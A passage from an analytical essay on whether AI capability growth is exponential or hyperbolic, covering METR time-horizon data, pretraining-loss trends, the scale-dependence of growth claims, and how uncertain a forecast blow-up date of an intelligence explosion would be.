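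Even without cheating, the estimates had become very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5's figure was exactly five hours, the central estimates imply a doubling time of two months, but the interval allows anything from about three weeks to two and a half years.

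Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of 228 tasks, mainly because only 5 of them take people 16 hours or longer. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not put an upper limit on the model's ability, although the results were consistent with an advance roughly on trend.

Choices in the analysis also affect the recent end of the curve most. A correction that METR (2026) made in March lowered recent task time horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less, which slightly flattened the trend. The overall doubling time is less sensitive to such choices. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that it changes by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although systematic errors in the human completion times could raise or lower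 the task time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

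### One exponential or two?

METR's 2025 paper compared how well a straight line, a hyperbola and an exponential fit data on models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fit much better than the other two. This is good evidence against hyperbolic growth over those six years, but the data include little of the faster growth that followed.

The simplest description of the longer record is two exponentials, with a doubling time of about seven months at first and three or four months since 2024. A single drop in the doubling time is not hyperbolic growth. The essay *METR Time Horizons* attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. AI companies were quickly raising the share of computing power they used for it. Since that share can't keep growing for long, the essay predicted a return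 to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

Epoch AI also found acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. But a fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, fitted a single straight line. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that had not been a focus of reinforcement learning.

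Part of the acceleration may come from METR's scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This would make progress look too fast while the best models' horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes. Those models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so the effect can't explain rapid growth after that.

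The evidence for more recent acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index rose about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the twelve months before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times. Both draw on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that AI research by AI was probably the main cause. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check that conclusion.

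If AI caused the pace of progress to double, it must be making researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra reasons that software is only one source of progress, so it would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. Hyperbolic models assume this feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research, but one doubling doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising.

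### The argument for shrinking doublings

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, popularized the idea of super-exponential growth in the task time horizon. In the super-exponential version of its accompanying timelines forecast, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. This corresponds to mildly hyperbolic growth, with b ≈ 0.15 in the growth equation (since 2^(−b) = 0.9).

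The forecasters gave two main reasons to expect faster-than-exponential growth. First, an AI that can already do a month's work probably needs few new skills to do two months' work, whereas going from one minute to two may require several. Second, if AI eventually matches people on tasks of every length, its task time horizon becomes infinite, and exponential growth can't reach infinity by a finite date. The AI Futures Model, which the same group published at the end of 2025, keeps this idea but relates doublings to effective computing power instead of directly to time.

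The blogger titotal objected in 2025 that such reasons might justify some acceleration but not this particular curve. The curve has a strong effect on the forecast. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the last, all future doublings together take ten times as long as the next one:

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

If the next doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the task time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The present level of AI doesn't affect this date, which would be the same whether the horizon starts at one hour or at one second. The assumed 10% does affect it. If each doubling took only 5% less time, the wait would be 80 months.

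The early results were well below the *AI 2027* curve. A reply to tdo pointed out that the super-exponential line in *AI 2027* reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, about ten times GPT-5's figure. The best model measured by then reached about five hours, but only at 50% success. The gap is evidence against the scenario's dates more than against shrinking doubling times in general, since a hyperbola with a later blow-up date could still fit.

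Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader criticism, using data from OpenAI and Google on AI's work inside the companies. For September 2026, an extrapolation of METR's measure gives 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

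Part of the gap is expected, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. Although a constant gap would not affect the shape of the curve, slower growth would, and Naam's evidence for slower growth covers only a few months. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that no model could complete. If a fifth of the requests at a company are impossible, no improvement in AI can raise the overall success rate above 80%.

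### The argument for levelling off

Both *AI 2027* and METR's trend imply rapid progress for years. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued rapid progress. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the 15 models that had set records up to November 2025 and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. The curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

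That comparison favours the logistic curve because of how the curves were fitted, not because of its shape. Ge and colleagues minimize errors in minutes, while METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of the task time horizon. Models from before 2023 hardly affect a fit in minutes, because their time horizons were so short that even a prediction several times too high is off by very little. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable.

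Later results contradict the simple logistic curve. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, which for this curve is in June 2025. The best models then had task time horizons of a little over an hour and a half, so the ceiling would be between three and four hours. Opus 4.5 was already above that. METR added Opus 4.6 eleven days after the date of the paper, and even the low end of the interval for its time horizon, 5.3 hours, is well above that ceiling.

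Their second model is harder to refute. It multiplies two logistic curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They prove that a product of several such curves can look roughly exponential for a long time, because a new technology takes off as an older one levels off. They also prove that the product flattens once the last curve has passed its inflection point. If this model is right, past steady growth depended on a supply of breakthroughs that might stop.

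The fit put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. By November 2026, some capabilities were still improving exponentially on METR's new tasks, and base models had started improving quickly again. The predicted slowdown had not appeared, although a few months is too short to rule out one that begins gradually. METR's objection to logistic fits also applies here, because small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling when only the early part of the curve is visible.

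### Pretraining loss since early 2026

The evidence about base models is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which its chief scientist published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). During pretraining, a model learns to predict text one piece at a time. The loss, or log-perplexity, is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the pieces that come next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely pieces.

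Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from the company's own code. They fitted two straight lines to the loss, which fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second. Standard scaling laws predict that the decline should slow, because each doubling of computing power should lower the loss by less than the one before.

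This is the sharpest acceleration in any of the published records, but it has a plausible ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI was catching up. The average fall from late 2022 to November 2026 is only about 0.05 a year. Catching up would produce a temporary burst, so another year or two at the new pace would be much better evidence of lasting acceleration.

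The shape of the curve may also be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions this worry of Ord's in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but doubts it. The test text is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces, which can alter the loss per piece. That change came in 2024, so it can't by itself explain a break in 2026.

A bigger limitation is that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the task time horizon grew from minutes to hours. The loss therefore showed none of the effect of reasoning.

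Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a mismatch in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss shows a break in trend, but two broader measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's MCI index, show no matching break. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers hypothesize that the gap may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

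### The same progress on different scales

Two measures can agree about which system is better and still give different growth curves. In Ord's chess example, players' Elo ratings are a logarithm of their strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The table shows a program that gains 100 points a year on an opponent of fixed strength, ignoring draws.

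| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The program's progress is linear in Elo, exponential in odds and levelling off in the chance of winning, and all three descriptions are correct. This weakens Thorstad's use of chess as a case where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains, because the gains are linear only when measured in Elo.

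The task time horizon has the same ambiguity, and its upper end adds another problem. Suppose that an agent has a fixed chance, q, of getting through each hour of work without a fatal mistake. Its chance of completing a task of H hours is q^H. Setting this to one half gives the 50% task time horizon:

H = ln(0.5)/ln(q)

Now let q rise in a straight line, from 50% today by ten percentage points a year.

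| Years from now | Hourly reliability (q) | 50% task time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 2 | 70% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 | 90% | 6.6 hours |
| 4.5 | 95% | 13.5 hours |
| 4.9 | 99% | 69 hours |
| 4.99 | 99.9% | 693 hours |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

Towards the end, H doubles each time the remaining time halves, which is hyperbolic growth with b = 1. Yet reliability never improves by more than ten percentage points a year over those five years, and it reaches 100% at the blow-up date. If the hourly chance of failure instead halved every year, q would never reach 100% and H would roughly double each year, which is close to exponential growth. Real agents don't fail at a constant rate, and METR's fitted curve is different, but its measure also goes to infinity when reliability becomes perfect at every task length.

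Ord compares an infinite task time horizon to a coordinate singularity in physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, contained an infinity at the black hole's outer boundary. Decades later, physicists established that the infinity came from the coordinates and that nothing there was physically infinite. Similarly, an infinite time horizon would only mean that an AI could do the kinds of task in METR's collection with perfect reliability. The AI might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and other systems could do harder tasks or use far less computing power.

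One argument for *AI 2027*'s curve is that an AI able to match people at every length of task would have an infinite task time horizon, so growth on that scale would have to become super-exponential at some point. This is correct, but the growth wouldn't require a feedback loop, because reliability could reach 100% gradually. Ord also doubts that longer time horizons, which measure duration and not speed, would shorten generation times much.

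### What stays the same when the measure changes

Some findings hold on any scale that ranks systems in the same order. Switching between such scales changes the number assigned to a level of capability, but not which of two models is better or when a model reaches that level. It is therefore safer to forecast when a model will be "able to do a month-long software task half the time" than when it will be "100 times more capable".

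Smooth rescaling also preserves a sudden change of pace. It multiplies the slope of a curve by a factor that depends only on the level reached, so the factor is the same just before and just after a break. The slope of OpenAI's loss would still change 7.1-fold at the break if Cotra and Denain had plotted perplexity instead. The Epoch Capabilities Index and MCI show no such break, so they can't simply be other scales for the same ability. They measure something else, which includes what models learn after pretraining.

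Whether capability growth is exponential depends on the scale used to measure it, and so does the truth of the weaker claim that it is super-exponential. Ord's capability curve, e^(0.05t²), eventually outgrows every exponential, but its logarithm, 0.05t², grows more slowly than any of them. A constant doubling time on METR's measure therefore reflects both AI progress and the use of human working hours as the scale.

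Whether a trend becomes infinite at a finite date can depend on the measure used. Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so they become infinite on the same date or not at all, and Ord's singularity theorem gives the same result for both. Reliability and the task time horizon are not similar, because reliability can't go above 100%.

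Two measures can also diverge because one covers more kinds of work. Ord suggests that even with unlimited effective computing power, AI might remain weak at tasks whose results can't be scored automatically, since much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The judgement tasks in METR's November update are an early example. By then, models had become very good at long coding tasks but still could not design an evaluation that METR wanted to use.

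## How well a blow-up date can be forecast

If a quantity follows a hyperbola, a forecaster can calculate its blow-up date. But even a small error in that date can make the forecast useless for the level of the curve just before it, whereas errors in forecasting an exponential build up gradually.

### The same mistake on two curves

If a forecaster overestimates an exponential's growth rate by Δg, the forecast for t years ahead is too high by a factor of

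e^(Δg × t)

Overestimating an exponential growth rate by one percentage point makes the forecast 11% too high after 10 years, 22% after 20 and 65% after 50. Each further decade multiplies the ratio of the forecast to the true value by about 1.1.

A hyperbola that starts at Y₀ with a growth rate of g follows

Y(t) = Y₀(1 − bgt)^(−1/b)

The bracket reaches zero at the blow-up date, 1/(bg) years away. Shortly before then the bracket is tiny, so a small error in g can change it by a factor of several. The table shows the effect of estimating today's growth at 2% a year when it is really 1.9%. For the hyperbola, b is 1.

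| Years from now | Exponential forecast is too high by | Hyperbolic forecast is too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 40 | 4.1% | 20% |
| 49 | 5.0% | 245% |
| 49.9 | 5.1% | about 2,500% |

The forecaster expects the blow-up after 50 years, and it comes after 52.6, so the date is off by only 5%. But in year 50, when the forecast goes to infinity, the real quantity is just 20 times its starting size.

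Someone who knows a hyperbolic curve can accurately date when it will cross a very high threshold without knowing the exact threshold, because the curve passes all such thresholds at nearly the same time. With b = 1 and 50 years to go, the quantity reaches a thousand times its present size 18 days before the blow-up, and ten thousand times about 16 days later. At a steady 2% a year, that tenfold increase takes more than a century.

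Random shocks add to the error on either curve. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested exponential forecasts on the costs of 53 technologies. They took the data up to a past date, forecast the following years and compared the result with what happened. In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount each year plus a random shock. For a forecast t years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the average squared error in the logarithm is roughly

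K²(t + t²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term in the bracket comes from shocks that accumulate, and the second from misjudging the average rate. The two are equal when a forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back.

Over the 33 yearly changes on record, the price of solar panels fell by about 10% a year, with typical shocks of 15%. The formula gives a typical error of a factor of 1.7 after ten years and 2.3 after twenty. The real errors are larger, because shocks in successive years tend to go in the same direction. The forecast is still useful, since the price falls to about a seventh in twenty years on this trend. Farmer and Lafond found that trends sometimes break, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting impossible. They also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks, which is a problem for forecasts of AI.

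### When b is close to zero

The time to blow-up, 1/(bg), grows without limit as b approaches zero. The table uses an initial growth rate of 15.4% a month, at which AI software would double every 4.5 months if the rate stayed constant.

| b | Time to blow-up | Level after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 17 months | 26 times the start |
| 0.2 | 32 months | 10 times |
| 0.05 | 11 years | 7.0 times |
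| 0.01 | 54 years | 6.5 times |
| 0 | never | 6.3 times |

In the last three rows, growth over one year looks almost the same, but the blow-up comes in 11 years, in 54 years or never. When b is small, one can forecast the near future well and still have no idea of the blow-up date.

An error of the same size in b also shifts the forecast date more when b is small. If b is 0.39, give or take 0.1, the blow-up is between 13 and 22 months away. If b is 0.15 with the same error, it is between 26 months and 11 years away. Several of the estimates for AI research range from negative to positive values of b, so they don't establish that a blow-up will happen at all.

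### Forecasting eruptions and landslides

Geologists have more practice with blow-up dates, which they use to forecast volcanic eruptions. Before some eruptions, the rate of small earthquakes rises in a way that the growth equation can describe, and the blow-up date is the forecast date of the eruption.

In *Challenges for forecasting based on accelerating rates of earthquakes at volcanoes*, Bell, Greenhough and colleagues (2011) simulated a series of earthquakes whose rate followed a hyperbola with b of about 1.4, then fitted both a hyperbola and an exponential to it. The hyperbola fitted the full record far better, but when they left out the last 20 days, the exponential fitted slightly better.

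Bell and colleagues' statistical test picked the right curve in 90% of simulations with complete records of 100 earthquakes, and in 70% with 20 earthquakes. Among real records, the hyperbola fitted better for an eruption of Etna in 1989 and for a piece of sandstone cracking in a laboratory. The exponential fitted better for Mauna Loa in 1984 and for two underground movements of magma at Kilauea. Bell and colleagues point out that these last three could also be hyperbolas that ended early, because a volcano may erupt well before the blow-up date.

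Even a forecaster who knows that the curve is a hyperbola can miss the date badly. *The limits of predictability of volcanic eruptions from accelerating rates of earthquakes* (2013) used simulated 500-day earthquake records that followed the curve exactly, apart from the random timing of individual earthquakes. When the forecaster knew the exponent, a tenth of the forecasts made 25 days before the eruption were off by more than 8 days. When the forecaster had to estimate the exponent, a tenth were off by more than 18 days, over 70% of the time left. Real volcanoes strayed from the curve, and forecasts for them had larger errors.

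*Towards Landslide Predictions* discusses a more encouraging case, the landslide at Mont Toc in Italy, where the slope slid faster and faster before it collapsed. With b = 1, one divided by the speed falls in a straight line, as 1/N does for population, and extending that line could have given the date of the collapse more than ten days ahead. This is known only in hindsight, and the slope's speed never became infinite. At some point creeping turned into outright sliding, and the equation no longer applied. But the date it gave for infinite speed was close to the date of the collapse.

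### Progress that comes at random

Roodman's simulations of world output gave a range of blow-up dates because random shocks disturbed growth. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* does something similar for AI research, with a model simple enough to solve exactly. It has three rules:

1. Each improvement multiplies the quality of AI software by the same factor, such as 2.
2. The wait for the next improvement is random and has no memory. However long researchers have already waited, the expected further wait is the same.
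3. Improvements arrive at an average rate proportional to Y^b, so they come faster as the software gets better.

Suppose that each improvement is a doubling, b is 0.39 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average. Each doubling then takes on average 76% as long as the last, and together the expected waits come to

4.5/(1 − 0.763) = 19.0 months

The smooth equation gives about 17 months because its growth speeds up during each doubling, whereas growth in the random model speeds up only when a doubling is complete.

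The 19 months are an average. For waits of this kind, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, equals the mean, so a wait that averages 4.5 months can easily last one month or ten. Adding up the squares of all the standard deviations gives

4.5²/(1 − 0.763²) ≈ 48.5

The standard deviation of the blow-up time is 7.0 months. The blow-up comes within 9.7 months in 5% of cases and takes more than 31.9 months in another 5%. The wait for the first improvement accounts for 42% of the variance, so a long first wait is enough to make the whole takeoff late.

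The spread depends heavily on the size of the improvements. In the table, the initial growth rate is the same in every row.

| Each improvement | Average blow-up | 5th to 95th percentile | Chance of blow-up within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | about 1 in 8 trillion |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
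| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

The blow-up date is more predictable when growth comes from many small improvements than from a few large ones, because random variation averages out over many of them. For a given average blow-up time, measured in units of the current wait, the relative spread is smallest when all the improvements are the same size.

The paper offers these numbers as illustrations, not as forecasts of AI. The model assumes that improvements are independent and never make software worse, that b stays constant, and that neither computing power nor data runs short. It also assumes that each improvement speeds up research immediately, and any fixed delay would remove the blow-up.

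### Why the forecast doesn't sharpen as the date nears

In this model, the forecast error in months shrinks as the blow-up date approaches, but only in proportion to the time left.

After each doubling, the process starts again with every expected wait multiplied by 0.763. The mean and standard deviation of the remaining time both shrink by that factor, so the standard deviation stays at 37% of the mean. This percentage also holds between improvements, because the time already spent waiting does not change the distribution of the time left until the next one. At any moment, the remaining time averages 4.22 times the current expected wait, with a 90% range of 2.15 to 7.10 times that wait.

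| Current expected doubling time | Average time left | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| 1 month | 4.2 months | 2.1 to 7.1 months |
| 1 week | 4.2 weeks | 2.1 to 7.1 weeks |

The best forecast of the blow-up date gets steadily later while no improvement arrives, then jumps earlier each time one does. Even an observer who knows b and the current arrival rate exactly can't forecast the date any better, because the uncertainty comes from waits that haven't happened yet. Charlemagne's hypothetical error also scaled with the time left, but it came from a wrong estimate of the growth rate, which more data could have corrected.

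### Why the average wait can be infinite

Not knowing b makes the blow-up date much more uncertain than random timing does. Suppose b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and growth again starts at 15.4% a month. The smooth blow-up comes after 6.5/b months, so the wait is longer than t months whenever b is below 6.5/t. For any t above 13, the chance of that is 13/t.

The chance that the wait is longer than 26 months is 50%. It is 11% for ten years, 1.1% for a century and 0.11% for a millennium. Because a wait ten times longer is ten times less likely, each tenfold range of waits adds the same amount to the average. Waits of ten to a hundred years add about 30 months, and waits of a hundred to a thousand years add another 30. These additions continue without end, so the average is infinite, even though every possible b above zero gives a blow-up at a finite date.

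The same happens whenever b could plausibly be just above zero. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* takes a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09 for the returns ratio r from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and fits a bell curve to the ratio's logarithm. This gives a 74% chance that r is above 1, the condition for a blow-up. If there is a blow-up, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7.4% chance that it takes more than ten.

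The average wait can therefore be infinite even when the typical wait is short. The infinite average comes from cases in which b stays constant and barely positive for centuries, which is hard to believe of any real technology. A median and the chance of no blow-up are more useful to report than the average, which mostly reflects how the forecaster treats extremely long waits.

### How long it takes to detect acceleration

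*The Singularity Has a Distribution* also calculates how soon an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. Under steady growth, the expected wait for a doubling stays at 4.5 months. Under acceleration, each expected wait is 76% of the previous one. The observer records a fixed number of waits, n, then decides once between the two hypotheses, with at most a 5% chance of error whichever is true.

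A single short wait proves little, since 36% of waits are under two months even when growth is steady. The evidence builds up as the hypotheses move apart. Let h be the proportional size of each improvement, so that h is 1 for a doubling, and let

ℓ = b × ln(1 + h)

Each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ if progress is accelerating. After k improvements, the hypotheses differ by kℓ, and the evidence in the next wait is proportional to the square of that difference. Adding up the squares over n waits gives about ℓ²n³/3. To keep this total at the level needed for a decision, n has to vary as ℓ^(−2/3). The full result, for small ℓ, is

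n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

where z is 1.645 for a 5% error. With doublings and b = 0.39, ℓ is 0.27 and the formula gives 3.19 × 2.39, or 7.6. Rounded up, that is eight doublings, which take 16.8 of the 19 months on average.

The formula is only approximate when ℓ is as large as 0.27. The required number of doublings is between 6 and 16 by the paper's exact bounds, and 9 by direct calculation. The chance of error is 6.4% with eight doublings and 3.3% with nine. The ninth doubling arrives after 17.3 months on average, when improvements are coming 11 times as fast as at the start and an average of 1.7 months remain before the blow-up.

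If progress consists of many small improvements, the observer can decide much earlier.

| Each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time of decision | Average time left | 5th to 95th percentile of time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months |
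| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.1 to 0.6 months |

The forecast date depends heavily on the size of a typical improvement, which nobody has measured. In the paper, it is a free parameter that doesn't correspond directly to anything in the data.

The test gives the observer more information than real observers have. The observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows the rate under steady growth, exactly how strong any acceleration would be, and that it would have begun with the first improvement on record. Real observers see papers, experiments and model releases instead. An observer who didn't know the starting rate would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, although the paper doesn't prove this. If b could be any positive number, however small, no fixed number of observations would guarantee a low error rate.

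In other ways, the test is too pessimistic. An observer could stop as soon as the evidence was strong, which might happen well before the ninth doubling. But checking after every improvement gives more chances for a false alarm, and the paper leaves open how best to design such an alarm. Real observers can also look at causes, such as how much research AI does without human help. The result is a good reason to doubt that timing data alone would give early warning of a takeoff made of large jumps, but it doesn't limit what other evidence could show.

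### What a finite record leaves open

The test also simplifies the question by allowing only two answers. Growth could accelerate for nine doublings and then follow a different pattern. For example, if b is 0.39 for those nine doublings and zero afterwards, software doubles about every 12 days from then on and never becomes infinite.

An observer can also wrongly rule out a blow-up. Ord points out that faster growth later can make up for slow growth now. A quantity whose growth rate falls for ten years can still blow up in the eleventh if the feedback becomes strong enough. Without strong assumptions about the equation, no one can tell from a finite record whether a quantity will blow up.

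Ord would still treat it as evidence for a blow-up if measurements showed the speed of growth, dY/dt, rising by more than 1% when capability rises by 1%, which means that b is positive in the growth equation. He also suggests tracking how that percentage changes, and how quickly and how far generation times could fall. But the outcome is extremely sensitive to small differences in b near zero, and measures of AI capability are rough. A measured b of 0.5 with a small error would therefore be informative, while one of 0.05 would be very little help in predicting the long run.

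Whether the improvement of computers looks exponential can depend on the length of the record. Farmer and Lafond treat it as exponential, but they cite studies of longer periods in which it was faster than exponential. They suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of about fifty years or less.

### Preparing before the evidence is in

A response that takes a fixed time to put in place has to start while progress is still slow. In the random model with doublings, the blow-up comes sooner than 2.15 times the current expected doubling time in only 5% of cases. For a response that takes 12 months to be ready in time with 95% probability, that doubling time must therefore be at least

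12/2.15 ≈ 5.6 months

when the work starts. The example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so it is already too late for 95%. Applying the paper's exact formula to later starts shows how quickly the chance falls.

| Start of a 12-month response | Expected wait for the next doubling | Chance of finishing before the blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| At the outset | 4.5 months | 86% |
| After one doubling | 3.4 months | 64% |
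| After two doublings | 2.6 months | 35% |
| After three doublings | 2.0 months | 12% |
| After nine doublings | 0.4 months | practically zero |

A government that waited for the nine doublings needed to establish acceleration would have no realistic chance of completing a 12-month programme in time. If dangerous capabilities appeared well before the blow-up, even the upper rows would overstate the chances.

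This supports the call in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* for policymakers to prepare urgently. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports a similar warning from AI pioneers. The argument can hold even if a blow-up is unlikely, because it depends on the harm from preparing too late. But on the estimates above, there is about a one-in-four chance that r is at or below 1, and a smaller chance that r is above 1 but the wait is many years. Early preparations therefore make most sense if they would also be useful without a takeoff, or if governments could keep them ready for a long time at low cost.

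It also makes sense to tie plans to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date, as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* suggests. A government could decide in advance which doubling time would trigger the next step. That trigger would depend on observed growth instead of a forecast, although choosing the threshold still requires an estimate of b.

Waiting would be less risky if AI sped up the response as much as it sped up research. If a 12-month task shortened in proportion to the doubling time, it would have the same chance of success whenever it began. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can't always leave the work to future AI systems. AI might draft a law in minutes, but a legislature would still need time to debate and pass it.

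## Whether a growth curve implies a horizon

Knowing a hyperbola's exact blow-up date, when it becomes infinite, would not tell forecasters whether that date limits what anyone can foresee or control. A "horizon" can be any of four dates, and only the blow-up date comes from the equation alone. The 1960 population formula stopped fitting decades before its blow-up date, so these dates can be far apart.

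| Possible meaning of "horizon" | In the 1960 population forecast |
|---|---|
| The blow-up date of the model | November 2026 |
| The date when the model stops fitting | The mid-1970s for growth rates, the 1990s for totals |
| The limit of what forecasters can foresee | Well after 2026, since the United Nations forecasts a population peak in the mid-2080s |
| A point of no return, after which nobody can change the outcome | None, since families went on to have fewer children |

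Foresight and control can also end at different times. A canoeist just above a waterfall can see what is coming but can no longer avoid it. Someone with a hand on a machine's off switch may not know what the machine will do next but can still stop it.

### From a curve to a horizon

To get from a growth curve to a date beyond which nobody can foresee anything, an argument needs four premises:

1. Some quantity follows a hyperbola.
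2. It keeps following the hyperbola until very close to t*.
3. The quantity matters, so its growth would transform the world.
4. Nobody can foresee anything beyond such a transformation.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed. World population stayed close to a hyperbola for much of the last two centuries, but income per person in the United States grew at a fairly steady rate. AI software would grow hyperbolically under full automation if the returns ratio were above 1, but we can't tell from the available estimates whether it is. The argument has further problems even if the first premise is true.

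### Why the curve must fail before t*

Physicists often take a singularity in a model as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before that point, and Ord suggests reading t* the same way. On this reading, the second premise is false if "very close" means all the way to t*, and the question is how long before t* the curve fails.

Even ordinary economic growth can't last forever. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky calculates that if the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

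This limit is about 230 doublings away, however long each doubling takes. Karnofsky estimates that an economy could keep doubling every year for at most 250 years, or every month for at most 20 years. Energy is a tighter limit. He cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

Some readers objected that people can create more value without using more matter. Karnofsky replies in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* with a deliberately extravagant example. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of today's world output, that a person could have a whole year of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy is such a person. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that total value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky counts ten times too many seconds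 in a year, but this changes the answer by only about 116 years.) After another 1,200 years of such growth, the economy would have to be 20 billion times more valuable than that.

He concedes that this doesn't prove such growth impossible. But a trend only a couple of centuries old is a poor reason to expect another 10,000 years of growth, and the example shows that the burden of proof is on those who predict it.

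A limit on size affects a hyperbola differently, because so much of the growth happens just before t*. Roodman's curve for world output is an example, although actual output has already fallen below it. In 2019 the curve was 28 years from t*, with b = 0.55. The table shows when various limits would end the curve's growth if energy use rose in proportion to output.

| Limit | Time left until t* | Output compared with 2019 |
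|---|---|---|
| Output can't double in less than a year | 3.2 years | 53 times |
| Output can't double in less than a month | 3.2 months | about 4,900 times |
| The economy needs all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 10 weeks | about 9,000 times |
| The economy needs the Sun's entire output | about 40 seconds | about 20 trillion times |

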